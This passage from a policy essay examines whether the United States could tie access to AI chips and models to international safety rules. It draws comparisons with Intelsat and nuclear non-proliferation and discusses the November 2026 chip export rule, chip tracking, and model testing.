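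1. The leader has something that other countries need and cannot soon replace.
2. The leader can grant access to it and take it away again.
3. The leader can tie access to safety rules.
4. Somebody can check whether members follow the rules.
5. The rules survive once other countries have caught up.

### What other countries cannot soon replace

In 1964 only the United States could put a satellite into geostationary orbit, and Europe needed fifteen more years to fly a rocket that could do it. No country has a lead like that in AI models. The best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best American ones by months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) treats a gap of up to nine months as a serious setback for China.

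The value of a nine-month lead in AI depends on the user. A tax office that translates letters would barely notice it, but it might matter to an army or a drug company. It would matter to everyone if AI began to improve itself quickly. Until then, many governments could do without the newest American model.

Chips are harder to replace. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the chip supply chain with the nuclear industry's. Export-controlled nuclear-related goods each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three. Buyers also cannot rely on a stockpile for long, because new chips soon outclass old ones. An AI company therefore has to keep buying, whereas a government with a satellite in orbit needed no further American help until the satellite wore out.

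Chips are therefore the closest match to the rockets that the United States once controlled alone, but it can restrict chips effectively only with help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

### Granting access and taking it back

Customers who bought American launches got their satellites into orbit without learning how to build the rockets. By contrast, a customer who gets a model's weights can run the model, alter it and pass on copies, and the supplier cannot recall it. A leader that publishes its best weights can therefore no longer offer access to them in exchange for safety commitments.

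A company can keep control of its model by running it on its own computers and selling access. It can then close a customer's account, but customers can still train their own, less capable models on its answers, a practice called distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic to prevent distillation have slowed Chinese developers. One of them, Z.AI, missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because the safeguards had improved, according to a person familiar with the matter. So companies can limit distillation, but they have to watch their customers closely, and an international forum would bring them many more customers to watch.

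Chips stay useful for years after delivery, and their owners can resell them. Belfield describes one remedy, a chip that needs a regularly renewed digital certificate and slows down or stops without it. That would make a chip more like a leased satellite channel, but it would also give buyers a good reason to look for another supplier.

### The November 2026 chip rule

American rules already kept the best AI chips out of China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) cites an estimate that such rentals could make up about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop these rentals.

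Under the rule described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power, which is about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. A frontier training run uses far more, so the rule also covers much smaller customers.

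Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among linked sites. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company.

These rules apply regardless of how safely a company develops AI, so a Chinese laboratory that passed every safety test would need the same licence as any other. A press release from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security describes the aim as preventing companies from getting round existing restrictions, and does not mention safety testing (BIS 2026). Washington is withholding access without offering to exchange it for anything, much as it once refused launches to protect Intelsat's business.

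The United States can attach conditions to chip exports. Rules that Mayer Brown (2026) described in January required exporters to certify that American customers had enough chips, check their buyers and keep barred parties from using the chips remotely. An earlier rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, came closer to an exchange because foreign data centres could win approved status by meeting baseline security requirements, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The requirements did not include model testing, but a government could add it.

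BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also put a licence control on the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026. Between those dates, it allowed some H200 sales to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that this policy is ambiguous and hard to enforce. Nvidia then stopped shipping those chips. A government that accepted lasting safety rules in return for American chips could reasonably doubt that the chips would keep coming.

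### What the controls may encourage

In the short run the new rule seems to be working. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that everyone now had less advanced computing and that the company's next models would probably take longer to train. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely.

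In the longer term, the rule gives China more reason to make its own chips, experts told the news agency AFP in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026). Alibaba already sells cloud computing and designs AI chips, and in September its chief executive called the newest one the most powerful in China. Huawei instead links 384 of its chips, each weaker than Nvidia's best, across 16 racks so that they work as a single computer, according to Geopolitical Monitor.

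China's government has also barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, which guarantees domestic manufacturers some customers. Burnham and Lazarow (2025), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, want the United States to respond by restricting the design software, packaging equipment and fast memory that Chinese chipmakers need. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that Beijing has threatened countermeasures.

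China's case resembles Ariane fairly closely. France wanted its own rocket before the Americans imposed their launch conditions, and China wanted its own chips before the restrictions of 2022, so in both cases the restrictions probably sped up an existing plan. But China's task is harder, because the machines that make the most advanced chips come from a single Dutch company. In 2024 Belfield thought Chinese self-sufficiency was years or even decades away. America's lead in chips should therefore outlast its lead in models, though nobody can say by how much.

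### Whether a project could be shared safely

A leader that could grant access may still think it too dangerous. Every government that joined a frontier AI project would bring more people who could steal the technology or use it for military purposes. AI companies' security is already weak. Belfield uses a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. A company at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but no AI company had reached that level in 2024. Stopping a foreign intelligence service is harder still.

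Belfield compares a private project, a US government project and one that the United States would run with its allies. He ranks the US government project first for security, the allied one second and the private one last. He ranks the allied project first on safety, legitimacy and avoiding conflict, but last on feasibility. These rankings rest on his judgment. If he is right, sharing the technology with allies would be less secure than a US government project but more secure than leaving it to private companies.

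In their report for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar mainly propose an inner group of founders with full technical access. They add that AI might one day monitor members well enough to keep them from using shared models for military purposes, and that governments would share more readily if defensive uses arrived before offensive ones. They describe both developments as far from certain.

The allies' hold on chip supply gives Washington another reason to share AI with them. Belfield imagines that if Washington shut them out, they might combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking with British and Canadian researchers to start their own project. He calls this very much a second-best option, partly because the East Asian allies rely on American military protection. This threat gives a country like the Netherlands a claim to membership, but it doesn't help Kenya or Peru.

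MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that the benefits of AI could be so large that an ally might accept a small share on terms that favoured the United States. They put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at more than $600 billion, and expect AGI to be worth far more. One percent of a $10 trillion market would be $100 billion, over four times the whole satellite market.

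Larger benefits make a project easier to found, but may make it harder to hold together. The leader has more reason to keep them for itself, and any member that pulls ahead has more to gain by breaking its promises. MacAskill and Hadshar leave open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

### Tying access to safety rules

Every country that joined Intelsat made the network more useful to the others. Its 19 founders formed 171 pairs of countries that could call each other, and the 83 members of 1972 formed 3,403. A safety rule for AI requires members to hold back, often by limiting how they use the access they receive. The leader has to offer enough to make those limits worthwhile without giving members the means to cause harm.

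Governments have exchanged access to nuclear supplies for commitments on their use, but such bargains can fail. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars its members from exporting nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA's safeguards cover it. Most countries accepted these terms. But India, which never joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

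Belfield proposes a similar pair of institutions for AI. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help members benefit from AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later complied could get the chips.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten describe a related plan by Robert Trager and others, under which an international organisation would certify states instead of inspecting companies. To be certified, a state would have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified states. Scholefield and colleagues propose their own treaty, under which any developer that wanted to train a model above a set amount of computation would have to pass audits of the model, its information security and its risk management.

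| Proposal | Who would check | What would follow from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of states | An international organisation would assess each state's compliance with its standards | Certified states would restrict AI trade with that state |
| International AI Agency | The agency would monitor companies and data centres | The agency would report it; the penalty would come from the chips agreement |
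| Secure Chips Agreement | Exporting states would rely on the agency's findings | Members would stop large exports of advanced chips |
| Conditional treaty | A network of national AI safety institutes | The network could pause development |

The chips agreement has the strongest incentive and needs the fewest signatures, since the companies that matter are in the United States and four allied places. It would also cover only a small number of expensive chips, which Belfield and his co-authors estimate at fewer than one in every 400,000 made.

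Similar objections arose in nuclear history. Countries without their own chip industry could see the agreement as dividing haves from have-nots, and Belfield expects Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent it if they lacked the required regulations. He also thinks China would probably stay out of the agency. American officials fear Chinese espionage, and China objects to the existing controls.

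Belfield reasonably replies that the controls already shut China out of the most advanced chips, whereas his agreement would give it a way to earn access. But the offer would be credible only if Washington were prepared to sell to a compliant China, and the November rule contains no sign of that.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could test models before release. A safety institute would ask the model for help with, say, a cyberattack and compare the results with what people can do without it. But rewording a question can change the score, and nobody can foresee every dangerous use. The UK AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot certify that a system is safe.

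Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argues that the tests are better at clearing weak models than at identifying dangerous ones. A model that cannot answer basic biology questions is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, but one that answers them well might not help either. He suggests a controlled trial of whether untrained people get further with the model than without it. Such a trial would be more convincing to a sceptical government, but slower and more expensive.

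The most thorough tests examine a model's internal workings, and an institute may be allowed to run them only on models from companies in its own country. Members would then have to trust each other's results. Open-weight models have to be tested before release, because afterwards users can retrain them to remove the safeguards.

Governments could also require companies to report planned training runs above a computation threshold and, under stricter versions, to wait for approval. There is little agreement on the threshold. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare range from 10^21 to 10^25 arithmetic operations, and MacAskill would set it at 10^27. The lowest threshold would cover a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. MacAskill's is about fifty times the computation that Belfield gives for GPT-4.

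Finding undeclared runs is more difficult. One method is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that replies late may be busy with undeclared work, though the inspector learns nothing about the work itself. This approach depends on frontier training needing huge amounts of concentrated computing. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if better methods cut the computation needed, or if developers could spread training over many places.

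Tracking chips looks like the most practical option. Belfield would start a registry with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, and add random inspections. The inspections need not be large, because checking 150 chips at random would give a 95 percent chance of noticing if one in fifty had gone missing from a data centre.

A chip's reply time could also help to prove its location. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a reply within four thousandths of a second means the chip is less than 600 kilometres away. Belfield says that a chip smuggled from Europe to China would answer a few microseconds late, but the delay would be about fifty thousandths of a second, which makes the check much easier than he suggests. A chip's location does not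 show who is renting it, so the November rule makes suppliers ask about customers.

Intelsat's engineers could tell whether an earth station met the standard by connecting it. Inspectors could count AI chips with similar confidence, but they could not yet be as sure that a model was safe.

### A mid-sized state's choice

Suppose a country of about 35 million people wants AI for its hospitals and tax office. It also has a growing data-centre industry. The United States offers its best models through a hosted service. In return, the country must test new models before release, report large training runs and let inspectors check its chips. The alternative is a free Chinese open-weight model that is several months older, runs on the country's own computers and comes with no such conditions.

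The numbers below are invented. In this example, following the American rules means a loss of 10, and each year there is a one-in-twenty chance of losing everything the Americans supply.

| | American models only | American models and chips | Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to public services | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Value to the data-centre industry | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Cost of the rules | -10 | -10 | 0 |
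| Risk of losing access | -5 | -7 | 0 |
| Total | 85 | 123 | 90 |

The country would not accept the rules in exchange for the better American model alone, but it would if the Americans also supplied chips. If the Chinese model were worth only 80, the American model would be enough without the chips. If the Chinese model were worth 90 and China could also supply chips worth 35 to the industry, its offer would total 125 and the country would reject the American one.

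The country could also take the American chips and run the Chinese model on them. To prevent that, Washington would have to regulate which models people used there, and a downloaded model can run on older chips that no inspector is watching. So the bargain could probably stop a large secret training run in the country, but not the use of an untested model. And a country that was never going to train a frontier model gives up little by promising not to. Restraint matters most from the states that could train one, above all China, and Washington is not offering them the chips.

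Real governments face a similar choice. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for the export and transit of powerful American AI chips. Fulcrum, a Southeast Asian policy publication, took this as a sign that Malaysia did not want a reputation as a weak link. Sixteen months later the United States added Malaysia to the countries that need licences, citing the risk that chips would end up elsewhere. Malaysia's controls may have been too weak, but other governments will notice that tightening them did not protect its access.

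The Washington think tank CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that tight limits under the 2025 rule might produce a rival set of AI technology and make China the leader in open-source development. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports a similar warning from critics, that countries would turn to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. Neither outcome is inevitable. Washington is also promoting its AI export packages, which carry American security standards abroad, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Safety tests could be included in the same packages, if the packages remained attractive enough for buyers to accept the tests.

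### After others catch up

Access stops being a reason to comply once another supplier offers the same technology without conditions. The conditions the United States placed on satellite launches lost their force when Europe's Ariane rocket began to fly. Some maritime safety rules lasted much longer, partly because ports could enforce them regardless of who supplied the equipment.

Nuclear trade is a more hopeful case, because the conditions outlasted the American lead. After India's 1974 test, the main exporters of nuclear technology, including the Soviet Union, agreed on common conditions for their sales. China joined the group in 2004. A country that disliked American terms could buy a reactor from Russia, but normally with IAEA safeguards too. The rival suppliers accepted these conditions because they also did not want more countries to have the bomb.

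A Secure Chips Agreement would need China to adopt similar safety conditions if its rules are to survive the loss of the American lead. If China instead exported comparable chips without such conditions, members could leave the agreement and lose little. Open-weight models would be the hardest part, because a developer can't enforce conditions on a model once it has published the weights. Chinese companies would have to test these models before release and hold back the dangerous ones, even though publishing them wins users abroad.
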